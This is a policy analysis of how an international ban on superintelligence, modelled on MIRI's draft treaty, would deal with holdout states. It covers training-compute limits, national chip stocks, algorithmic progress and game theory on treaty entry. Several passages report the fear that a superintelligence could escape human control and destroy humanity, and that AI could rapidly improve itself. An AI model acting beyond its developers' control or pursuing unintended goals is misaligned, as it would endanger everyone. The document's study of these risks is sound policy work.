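# Holdout States and a Global Ban on Superintelligence

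## What a prohibition would forbid and who would be outside it

A prohibition on superintelligence would be an international agreement in which states promise not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to stop anyone in their territory from developing it. ASI means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and many AI companies say they aim to build it. Supporters of a ban mostly fear that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that the first one could kill everyone. Others might welcome a halt because they worry about mass unemployment or about one country gaining a decisive military lead. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

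No such prohibition is in force as of December 2026. In September, Andrea Miotti (2026) was still calling on governments to adopt one in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The United States and China agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the dialogue is a channel for talks, not a ban.

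A handful of draft texts exist. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles with commentary and describes many of its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise. Like any treaty, the MIRI draft would bind only the states that joined it. But it aims to prevent anyone anywhere from building superintelligence, so it also has to deal with everyone outside the agreement.

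### What the MIRI draft would forbid

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is a computation that adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. The draft's definition covers anything that optimizes the weights, from the first pass over a huge dataset (pre-training) to later adjustments (post-training).

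Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. The draft measures hardware speed separately, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

The central rules are limits on FLOP:

| Size of the run | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
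| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the maximum, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. The ban would therefore have stopped ordinary commercial work at the leading companies more than a year ago, even though no one had built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the low limits by arguing that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, that computing is the available proxy, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A technical body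 could exempt products such as self-driving cars and medical software.

Limits on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. Parties would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into declared facilities, which inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one a well-funded university lab might own. An undeclared cluster of exactly that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

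The draft also restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis stays legal. Scher and colleagues admit that the research limits are controversial. They argue that the limits are needed because better algorithms have cut the computing required for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed limit on FLOP would allow more dangerous models every year, and eventually consumer computers would be enough to train them.

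The United States and China would run all this. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, with a veto for each, and other states would join the agreement later. (A separate 2025 proposal, the middle-power draft, would start without either of them.)

Some of the draft's provisions would affect states that have not joined. Parties would refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-participants. Each party would also have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against ASI development in those states. Article XII would permit Protective Action, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military strikes, against a non-participant as well as a party, but only as a last resort.

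Article II makes the prohibition broader than it sounds. It defines ASI as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is a very high bar, but any unauthorized development beyond the training limits is also presumed to be an attempt to create ASI. A state that never signed could therefore face Protective Action for training a model of a size that was normal in 2025, whatever the model's purpose.

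### Who would be outside

States could find themselves outside such an agreement for quite different reasons, and the differences matter for what a coalition should do about them.

The obvious worry is a state that has, or could get, the chips and engineers to attempt superintelligence and refuses to join. Two nuclear treaties have had capable holdouts. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. No state with a nuclear arsenal has joined the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, as Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia* notes. Scher and colleagues expect that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or militaries, will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic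 interests. So Russia, France and Britain might refuse, as might the United States and China, which are supposed to lead.

States with no frontier developers and few advanced chips may also stay out, either from indifference or because joining costs money. In a November 2025 post on non-party states, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate over the cost, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity to do it with.

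A state that does not seek superintelligence itself can still matter if it hosts people who do. It might let a foreign company build a data centre, or take in a laboratory that had to close elsewhere. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips remotely in a third. Their draft would forbid parties to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research, so it would cover the company and the employee if their governments had joined. The third country's government would not be bound unless it had joined too.

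Finally, the draft allows a party to withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After that it remains exposed to Protective Action like any other outsider. The MIRI team regards would-be leavers as an outsized risk, because the coalition is supposed to contain most of the world's AI hardware and a departing member may hold a good deal of it. North Korea set the precedent when it withdrew from the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence seems to have little reason to surrender its chips first, and Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are "challenging" in practice.

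A state that could build superintelligence, or that hosts large data centres, is a holdout if it refuses to join the ban. So is a former party that keeps its hardware and will not return. A state that has not joined and could not build or host anything is just a non-participant. A state's label can change quickly, since a country with no chips becomes a host on the day a foreign company opens a large data centre there.

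Formal membership is also a poor guide to behaviour. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for their agreement, which would cover Taiwan for most practical purposes without making it a formal member.

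A state that signs and then cheats in secret is a different case from these. It raises the problem of verification, or how parties check that others are complying, which has its own literature. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, each data centre would have special-purpose hardware, and a jointly trusted facility would run checks on private data.

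That kind of scheme depends on cooperation. A party to the MIRI draft would have to register its chips and open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection. A state outside the agreement has no such obligations, so the coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies, informants and trade records to monitor it. An outsider may also have no reason to hide. If its government announces a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the coalition no longer has to detect the run but still has to decide what to do. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* accordingly addresses the two objections in separate posts. The objections overlap because a party that wants to cheat might do so on the territory of a state that has not joined.

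### Why one holdout might be enough

Most treaties can work when a few states stay out. The NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though four countries acquired weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single non-signatory building it, an outcome they compare to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise argues that one careless project outside the coalition could cancel out the restraint of every state inside it.

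Partial membership might even make things worse, because the states most worried about the danger would stop while the least worried continued. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement against anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

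All of this rests on the premise that anyone's superintelligence endangers everyone, including the country that builds it. The MIRI authors hold this view because they think current methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend, so it would matter little which country built it. They do not claim to prove this in the draft, and they do not need certainty, since they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

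If the premise is wrong and a builder can control its superintelligence, a holdout would still matter a great deal to its rivals because, as Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge, an obedient superintelligence might bring its owner unrivalled military and economic power. But states would be harder to persuade. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join once they understand the risk, which makes sense if building superintelligence is suicidal. If building it would instead bring that power, a well-informed government has a reason to stay out. If superintelligence conferred only an ordinary advantage, the coalition could tolerate a few holdouts, as the NPT's members have.

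A holdout could also wreck the agreement without completing a superintelligence. The MIRI team describes a state that rushes to build one because it believes it can finish before anyone stops it. Other governments would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had chips of their own and doubted that sabotage would work, they might quit the agreement and join the race. Fear of being overtaken is enough to cause this, whether or not superintelligence would lead to extinction.

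A state without the means to build superintelligence does not pose this kind of threat. The MIRI team says that many of the problems with non-parties go away if they do not have the chips. The claim that one holdout could defeat the agreement therefore applies to states capable of building superintelligence, and the number of states that haven't signed is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

### What harmless outsiders still cost

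The same post argues that even states which pose no direct threat are a burden, because someone has to watch them. The burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders and few parties to share the work, and this makes joining less attractive to the next small country.

Forbidden research could also move to countries outside the ban. A party to the ban could secretly relocate its work to an unmonitored country, and the mere possibility would erode trust among the other parties. Researchers could move on their own too. Since few people can advance frontier AI, the arrival of even a handful could make a previously harmless country a concern.

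The remaining burden is commercial. Companies outside the agreement would not pay for compliance and could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining. The MIRI team thinks this reluctance could spread from country to country. This is plausible, but it applies to fewer states than the post suggests, because selling AI services competitively takes a lot of modern chips. The team itself expects that countries without them could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. Most of the undercutting companies would be in states that already have large data centres, which the coalition would be worried about anyway.

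## Estimating which outside states could build superintelligence, and how fast

A coalition would not have enough inspectors and spies to watch every outside state equally, so it would have to work out which ones could build a dangerous system. That depends on each state's access to chips, electricity, money, skilled people and an existing model to build on. Chips matter most because they are the hardest to get. A government can borrow money, build power stations and download a model, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that produces many of the public figures on who has how much computing power.

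### From chips to training time

The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips perform each second. An H100 can perform 989 trillion, but in a real run it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40% of its top speed, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which gives these times:

| H100s | Size of run (FLOP) | Time | Power for the chips | Price of the chips |
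|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^24 | 5 years | 16 kilowatts | $0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 29 days | 1 megawatt | $34 million |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 290 days | 10 megawatts | $340 million |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 29 days | 100 megawatts | $3.4 billion |

The last two columns use Epoch AI's figures of about 1,000 watts per chip and $34,000 for an H100 at its release in 2022. Buildings, cooling and networking would add a good deal. The times are rough as well. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic about doubles a chip's speed, so a state in a hurry could halve them. (The two years quoted earlier for a 16-chip cluster is what the same formula gives if the chips run at full 16-bit speed without pause.)

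A modest cluster of a thousand H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The same cluster could complete a training run of either size in four to five months.

The frontier models of 2026 are much larger, but it is hard to say by how much because the leading companies no longer publish the figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in frontier training compute at four- to fivefold a year, but has little data on closed models after early 2025. The hardware gives a better idea of the scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A training run using a tenth of them for three months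 at 40% utilisation would reach about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same utilisation, a state with 10,000 H100s would need most of a year to do a fifth of that, 10^26 FLOP, which OpenAI's whole fleet could do in under two days.

An estimate of a country's capacity should count its total chips, not just those in its biggest data centre, because a large run can be spread across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several scattered groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

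Electricity and money would not stop many governments at the scale shown in the table. Ten megawatts is a small load for a national grid. Cheap power also gives a country little advantage. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), written for the World Bank, models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing AI computing differs between them by only 12–20%, because hardware is most of the cost and has a world price. It concludes that energy-rich developing countries will struggle to export computing, since buyers worry about their regulation and financing. A holdout training its own model has no buyers to reassure, so a coalition could not count on this obstacle to stop it.

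*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Only a handful of states could pay for such a system.

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. Some of them live outside the countries where the chips are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks Switzerland and Singapore highest for AI researchers and developers per head, though neither is home to a leading AI company.

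### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 18% of that is 3.6 million, enough for 360 of the 10,000-chip projects in the table.

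Little of this capacity has gone into frontier training. Poleg charts Epoch AI's model database by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models. Host governments also have less access to the spare capacity than the total suggests. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing, and Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A data centre in a third country may well belong to an American cloud company, which would be subject to US government authority, but the host government could seize the building. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between company headquarters and physical sites in 47 countries and territories, and caution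 that neither is enough to give a government control.

Model counts show a similar gap. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, lists 104 new large language models from the United States in 2024–25. The second-highest count is 62, and the rest are nine or fewer.

France probably has the most complete set of inputs outside the two leaders. Its company Mistral trains its own models and has raised $830 million in debt for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the site has roughly 35,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks. Mistral wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. However, the chips are American, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds the same dependence in most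 national AI projects. (CNAS is a Washington think tank.)

The Gulf states have money and sites, but their plans are much bigger than anything they have running. HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, plans to install up to 600,000 chips of the GB300's generation, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). That would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But under 5% of the chips of this generation that the index tracks worldwide are in operation, and about 80% have only been announced. The United Arab Emirates has also announced a multi-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI expects that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following this year's war in Iran, could slow such investment.

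The Gulf lacks experience in building frontier models, but it can buy some. In August 2026, the French company Mistral announced a partnership with HUMAIN to develop AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider region (Mistral, 2026). A coalition that assessed France and Saudi Arabia separately would miss what they could do together.

India has plenty of engineers but is short of chips and money. The government's IndiaAI Mission supports Sarvam AI, which has built a model with 105 billion parameters. The mission has a budget of $1.1 billion, according to *$100B sovereign AI boom* by the investment research firm Sacra, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing this year. The news aggregator *AI Industry Insight* puts India's government-backed stock at over 58,000 chips, including 20,000 that the government had just announced.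 If all of them were H100s working on a single run, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days. The chips are probably of several types and spread across many users, so a real run would probably take longer.

South Korea and Japan are both trying to develop everything from chips to models at home, with state budgets of several billion dollars. South Korea starts with an advantage in hardware because Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three companies that make most of the fast memory in AI chips, which Epoch AI describes as the chips' most expensive component. Japan came fifth in an earlier Epoch AI ranking of computing power reported in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, behind the United States, China, the European Union and Norway. Norway's place ahead of Japan suggests that a few large data centres can move a small country well up the list.

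Israel, Russia and North Korea are harder to assess. Israel's strength is its people. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build superintelligence safely, opened with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In Russia, Sberbank and Yandex train their own language models, but Western export bans have stopped them from buying advanced chips legally since 2022. Chip counts for secretive states are unreliable. Even for China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known total as a lower bound because the country publishes so little.

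North Korea has no known AI cluster of any size, and its most useful asset is probably its hackers. Microsoft says they already use an AI tool to break into technology companies' systems, according to a summary in seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). The hackers might steal a model, but North Korea would still need chips to improve it.

These figures will be out of date within about a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total computing power grows as fast as sales and the outsiders' share stays the same, a coalition formed at the end of 2028 would face about six times as much computing power outside its two leading members as one formed now.

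### Starting from someone else's model

The training times above assume that a state starts from nothing, which it would rarely have to do. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and no agreement could recall the copies already downloaded. A holdout that starts with one of these models can skip pre-training and use its chips for further training instead.

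The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP for such further training, which a thousand H100s would use up in three days and 16 H100s in six months.

A state could also copy a closed model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Sacra describes campaigns that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the reasoning abilities of Anthropic's Claude. Distillation needs a model that is still online, so a coalition could limit it by restricting access.

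A holdout would gain the most by stealing the weights of a frontier model, because it would then have the result of a training run it might never have managed alone. Scher and Thiergart count protection against such theft among the measures that governments need to start on early. The holdout's engineers would still have to work out how to produce a better model themselves, since the weights don't include that knowledge.

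### How much better algorithms would help

A holdout's chips would also become more useful as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as the MIRI paper assumes, it falls 243-fold (3^5) in five years. At 40% utilisation, about 8,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in one year. The next table shows how many H100s would match the result of that run five years later, for several rates of progress.

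| Yearly fall in computing needed | Fall over five years | H100s needed to match a 10^26 run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold | 1,050 |
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 250 |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 33 |
| 4-fold | 1,024-fold | 8 |

At the threefold rate, a state could reproduce a 10^26 model with 33 chips, only about twice the threshold above which parties would have to declare a cluster under the draft. At a fourfold rate, it could stay below that threshold. The table probably understates somewhat how many chips a state would need, because it assumes that methods developed on large clusters work equally well on small ones.

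The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that Scher and colleagues cite. It describes progress before OpenAI introduced reasoning models later that year, which improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply. The rate in 2025 and 2026 may well have been higher, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it. Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing, equal to about two years of normal progress.

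Progress would surely slow from this rate if the United States and China stopped their own research, though by how much is a guess. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so research needs chips as well as people, and a ban would shut down the companies that have the most of both. A medium-sized country working alone would have to find improvements with a small fraction of the resources that produced the threefold rate. About 1.5-fold a year seems more reasonable for such a country. At that rate, a 10^26 run would still take about 1,000 chips after five years, and a coalition could hope to notice a cluster of that size. However, the holdout would have every paper published before the ban, and possibly some former employees of the companies that closed.

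The best argument for the draft's unpopular limits on research is that if parties stopped large training runs but kept publishing better methods, a holdout could use those methods without doing the research itself.

### How long catching up would take

The MIRI paper bases its catch-up times, six months for China and a couple of years for the next country, on rankings by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

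The Chinese figure still looks about right. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best closed ones in quality. Such comparisons leave out any models the leading companies have not released.

The estimate of a couple of years is harder to check, because no third country has a model close enough to the frontier for the gap to mean much, but chip counts offer an indirect test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Mistral's site near Paris, which was coming into operation in mid-2026, has about a third of that. By this measure, the strongest company outside the United States and China is more than two and a half years behind. But Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing and are still close to the frontier, so a country can be short of chips without being equally far behind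 in ability. A couple of years is plausible for France but much too short for a country like North Korea.

A ban would lengthen these gaps in one way and shorten them in another. Followers learn a lot from leaders' papers and models, and a ban would end that help. But it would also stop the frontier from moving, which would make old chips more valuable to whoever has them. By Epoch AI's count, the median leading chip has stayed in use for frontier training for 3.9 years after its release, because rivals then move on to faster chips. A holdout with no rivals could use its chips until they broke.

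A holdout that caught up with the 2026 frontier would still have to get from there to superintelligence without anyone to follow. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take.

### What nobody knows

Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence requires. It might take 10^27 FLOP or 10^30, or someone might invent a method that makes the count irrelevant. On 35,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes a little over two years and one of 10^30 takes more than 2,000. France is already a potential builder if 10^27 is the correct figure, but no single outsider comes close if it is 10^30. The calculation is therefore much more useful for ranking outsiders than for estimating when one of them would succeed.

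AI systems that do AI research could also change the ranking. Researchers at MIRI fear a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and produces something far beyond human ability within months or a few years. For a holdout, such systems would mainly make up for a lack of skilled people. The holdout would still need chips, because every copy of an AI researcher has to run on hardware that could otherwise be running experiments. Newer chips are also especially good at running AI agents. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. A state that could no longer buy new chips would miss most of that gain.

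A country with many chips and few experts, such as Saudi Arabia, would become a much more serious candidate to build superintelligence if a downloadable model could do the experts' work. Limits on training would not help, because the model would already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, and that this would be more invasive. Coalition members would face more inspections. In a country outside the coalition, a data centre that serves chatbots to the public could also be doing AI research on the same chips, and the coalition would have trouble detecting it.

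## Deciding which states must join before the agreement takes effect

Under the MIRI draft, the agreement would start with the United States and China and add other states later. The draft's closing articles cover revision and withdrawal but set no minimum membership for the agreement to take effect, as large treaties usually do. For a ban on superintelligence, that minimum would determine how long willing states wait for reluctant ones, and how exposed they are if they don't wait. Much of the theory on this comes from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies why some environmental treaties attract nearly every state and others only a handful.

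### Why states leave restraint to others

No outside authority can make a state join a treaty or stay in one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that would hold together without outside enforcement. Such an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model that can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 20 identical states. Restraint by one state lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 3. If all 20 showed restraint, each would end up with 60 − 10 = 50. But a state acting alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so no state wants to go first.

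| States restraining themselves | Each of them gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | – |

Four states form the smallest group whose members gain from the agreement. If one of them left, the other three would do better to abandon the agreement too, and the departing state's payoff would fall from 2 to zero, so none has a reason to leave. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it already gets 12 as a non-member and would get only 5 as a member. The agreement therefore stops at four members, and the 20 states together get 200 instead of a possible 1,000.

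The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit (here 10/3, so four). An agreement therefore attracts more members when there is less to gain from cooperating. If the benefit were 1 instead of 3, 11 states would join, but universal restraint would be worth only 10 to each state. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out a version in which ten states choose how much pollution to cut. Only three sign, and they achieve about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

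A penalty on outsiders can change the result. A state that refuses to join saves 10 but loses the 3 that its own restraint would have brought it, so it comes out 7 ahead. Any penalty above 7 therefore makes joining the better choice, however many others have joined. With a penalty of 8, the fifth state would get 4 by staying out and 5 by joining.

If the penalty works, it never has to be imposed. But punishing an outsider usually hurts the punishing states too, and *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) points out that a harsher penalty hurts them more, which makes the threat harder to believe. A penalty may also be weak while membership is small. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. Its total loss passes 7 only when there are 15 members. States prefer to stay out below that number and all want to join above it. The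 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with outsiders, has a tipping point of this kind.

### When one holdout undoes the benefit

In that model, each state's restraint adds a little to the total, as with pollution. A ban on superintelligence would be different if, as the MIRI researchers believe, a single capable holdout could kill everyone.

Suppose that ten states could build superintelligence, that each would give up benefits worth 10 by holding back, and that each values avoiding the disaster at 30. If all ten hold back, each gains 20 overall. If even one goes ahead, the others lose 10 without avoiding the disaster. A state should therefore hold back if it expects the other nine to, even without a penalty for refusing, but it has no reason to if it expects any of them to refuse. The two stable outcomes are that every state joins or that none does, so each state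 needs assurance that the others will join.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds the same pattern for a climate catastrophe with a known threshold, provided that avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Treaties are good at giving this sort of assurance. He discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six students had to put at least €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. Each student started with €40, and if their group fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Only half of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the students could not talk to each other.

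He then calculates that under a treaty each player would pay €20 and keep €20. If one dropped out, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them, leaving the deserter to pay the remaining €36 and keep €4, so nobody would want to drop out. A ban on superintelligence could not punish a deserter this way, because its members cannot make up for a holdout by restraining themselves more and would have to stop or persuade it.

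The analysis so far assumes that every state agrees about the danger. Now suppose that states disagree, and that a government would lose 1,000 from a disaster and 10 from restraint. Joining is worthwhile if the government thinks its own programme has more than a 1% chance of causing the disaster. A government that puts the chance at 0.1% will refuse to join but will be glad if its rivals hold back, so it free-rides as the fifth state did in Barrett's model.

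A government's choice also depends on what it expects to gain from superintelligence. If it expects wealth and power worth another 190, it gives up 200 by holding back, and it should join only if it puts the chance of disaster above 20%. Two governments could both put that chance at 10%, a risk MIRI calls intolerable, and still make opposite choices. A coalition would therefore have to find out how likely each capable state thinks disaster is and how much it expects to gain, as well as how many chips it has. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

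Agreeing that the danger is real may not be enough either. Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be makes little difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for triggering it usually destroys cooperation. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence requires, so a government can tell itself that its next training run is probably safe, and it will often be right. This is the ordinary free-rider problem again, because the government would keep the whole benefit of the run while everyone shared the small added risk.

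One solution is to set the limit so low that everyone agrees it is safe. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is an attempt at this. Barrett models a similar approach for states that know the outer edge of the danger zone, but he finds that it works only in very limited circumstances. A low limit is also more burdensome to obey, and a state that exceeds it slightly can plausibly argue that it has harmed nobody. A ban would probably need penalties even among states that accept that the danger is real.

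### Required states and percentage thresholds

An entry rule can provide some of the missing assurance. If the ban binds nobody until all ten capable states have ratified it, a government can sign without risk. If it takes effect with five members, those five each lose 10 and gain nothing unless the rest join. In practice, the members' companies would have to stop training while companies elsewhere caught up.

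The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows what can go wrong with the stricter approach. It opened for signature in 1996 and more than 170 states have ratified it, but after 30 years it is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. These states had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. India objected to the rule and refused to sign, which was enough by itself to block the treaty. By the end of 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of India, the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification that year.

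The nuclear test-ban treaty has been of some use even though it has not taken effect. Most nuclear states stopped testing, and in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea announced any tests. A global network of sensors already monitors for explosions, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. A superintelligence ban would suffer more from such a delay, because software leaves no seismic signal and the draft relies heavily on inspectors inside data centres.

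If a treaty can take effect only after every state on a list ratifies it, each listed state has a veto, which it can use to block the treaty or to demand favours. The risk that at least one state won't ratify grows quickly with the length of the list. If each state has a 95% chance of ratifying and they decide independently, the chance that all of them ratify is about 90% for two states, 60% for ten and 10% for 44. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments watch each other and so don't decide independently.

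The Paris Agreement on climate change was more permissive. It required 55 states that together produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to join, but it didn't name any of them. It took effect in November 2016, less than 11 months after governments adopted it. The United States and China, which joined together that September, produced about 38% of emissions by the official count, so the other states could have reached 55% without either of them.

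The quick start did little to reassure anyone, because states set their own targets under the agreement and face no penalty for missing them. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett calls enforcement the biggest challenge for such agreements, partly because a country may not want to cut its emissions without assurance that others will too. The thresholds also applied only once, so the agreement stayed in force when the United States left in 2020 and, after rejoining in 2021, left again in January 2026.

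A percentage threshold can also create a hidden veto. The earlier Kyoto Protocol required ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the rest could not reach 55% without Russia, and the protocol took effect only in 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

This problem would be worse for AI because computing power is so concentrated. The United States, with about 72% of it, would satisfy a 55% threshold alone. Any threshold above 28% would give it a veto, and even a 90% threshold could be met without China, which has about 10%. Requiring a minimum number of states instead would not help much, since 55 countries with hardly any chips could join without making the world safer.

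It seems better to name the United States and China and to use a percentage for the others. The agreement might take effect when both had joined along with states holding, say, two-thirds of the remaining computing power. No third country could then block it unless it held more than a third of that remainder. There is a case for also naming the few states that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines, because the coalition could not cut off holdouts without them, but each would gain a veto. (A coalition that starts without the two leaders, as the middle-power draft proposes, would need a much lower bar.)

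Another possible list of required states is the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserves seats for all five on a 15-member council. Reserving a seat for Russia is less risky than requiring Russia to ratify, since the council could still meet without Russia.

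Some experimental evidence supports making an agreement take effect only once enough states have joined. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), groups of players decided whether to tie trade to contributions to a public good. In some groups, a single vote could impose the link on everyone. In others, the link took effect only if a majority, set at the tipping point, voted for it. Groups that needed a majority created the link less often, but it was more likely to succeed when they did, and they ended up better off overall. However, the players could fail without serious consequences, whereas a failed vote on a superintelligence ban might leave several companies racing to build it.

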